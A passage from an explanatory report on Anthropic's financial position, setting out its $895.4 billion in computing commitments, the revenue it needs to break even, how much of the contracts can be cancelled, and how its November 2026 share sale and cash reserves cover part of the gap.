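| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
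| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | About $30 billion |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside this total. The average for the 2030s and 2040s is low only because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts for those years.

Anthropic needs roughly $92 billion of revenue in the next twelve months to break even if it counts the whole $69.8 billion for these contracts as an expense and its running costs other than computing stay the same. Those other costs came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge, or $23 billion a year. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July, so Anthropic would need only modest growth to break even. From late 2027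 to 2030, it would need nearly $140 billion a year.

The calculation is crude. Part of the money buys chips, whose cost Anthropic can spread over several years, and the company will probably hire more people and buy more computing than it has already ordered. Still, it shows that Anthropic is betting on continued revenue growth. If revenue keeps growing as it did in 2026, the company can easily pay for its commitments. If revenue stopped growing at $80 billion, Anthropic would lose about $12 billion in the first year even with a serving margin above 80%, and far more in later years.

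Tully examined seven of the largest contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, or $441 billion. But Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis stressed that the company can leave some of its short-term agreements at 90 days' notice. He also compared Anthropic's commitments with OpenAI's, which had reached $1.4 trillion when OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, or 70 years of revenue. Anthropic's $895 billion is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate.

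Anthropic has raised a great deal of money to cover the gap. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), above the range of $70 to $78 in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The sale of 1.127 billion shares closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). About 24 million of those belonged to existing shareholders, so the company received about $91.6 billion before fees, plus the proceeds of a private sale to other investors. Together with the $132 billion of cash and short-term investments it had in September, this covers about a quarter of its commitments.

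The rest has to come from customers or new investors. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's obligations are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, a fifth of what Anthropic has to pay its suppliers within a year.
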